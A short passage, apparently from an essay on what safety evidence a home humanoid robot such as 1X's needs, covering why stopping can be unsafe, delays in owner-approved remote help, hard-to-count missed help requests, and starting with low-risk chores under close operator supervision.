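A home humanoid may be lighter and slower than either, but it probably needs the most evidence. Stopping is not always safe for a robot that is holding a hot pan or helping someone out of a chair, and one that cuts power to its legs may fall on a child. Help may also come late for reasons unrelated to staffing, since 1X's operators need the owner's approval to connect, and an owner who is asleep or has collapsed cannot give it. Times when the robot should have asked for help but didn't are especially hard to count in a home, because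 there are few bystanders to complain and good privacy rules limit the recordings reviewers can watch. Homes also differ, so 1,000 requests handled successfully in ten homes are weaker evidence than the same number across 500. The company could start with chores the robot can drop at any moment, such as folding towels, and keep one operator per robot for anything involving heat, blades or a person's weight.
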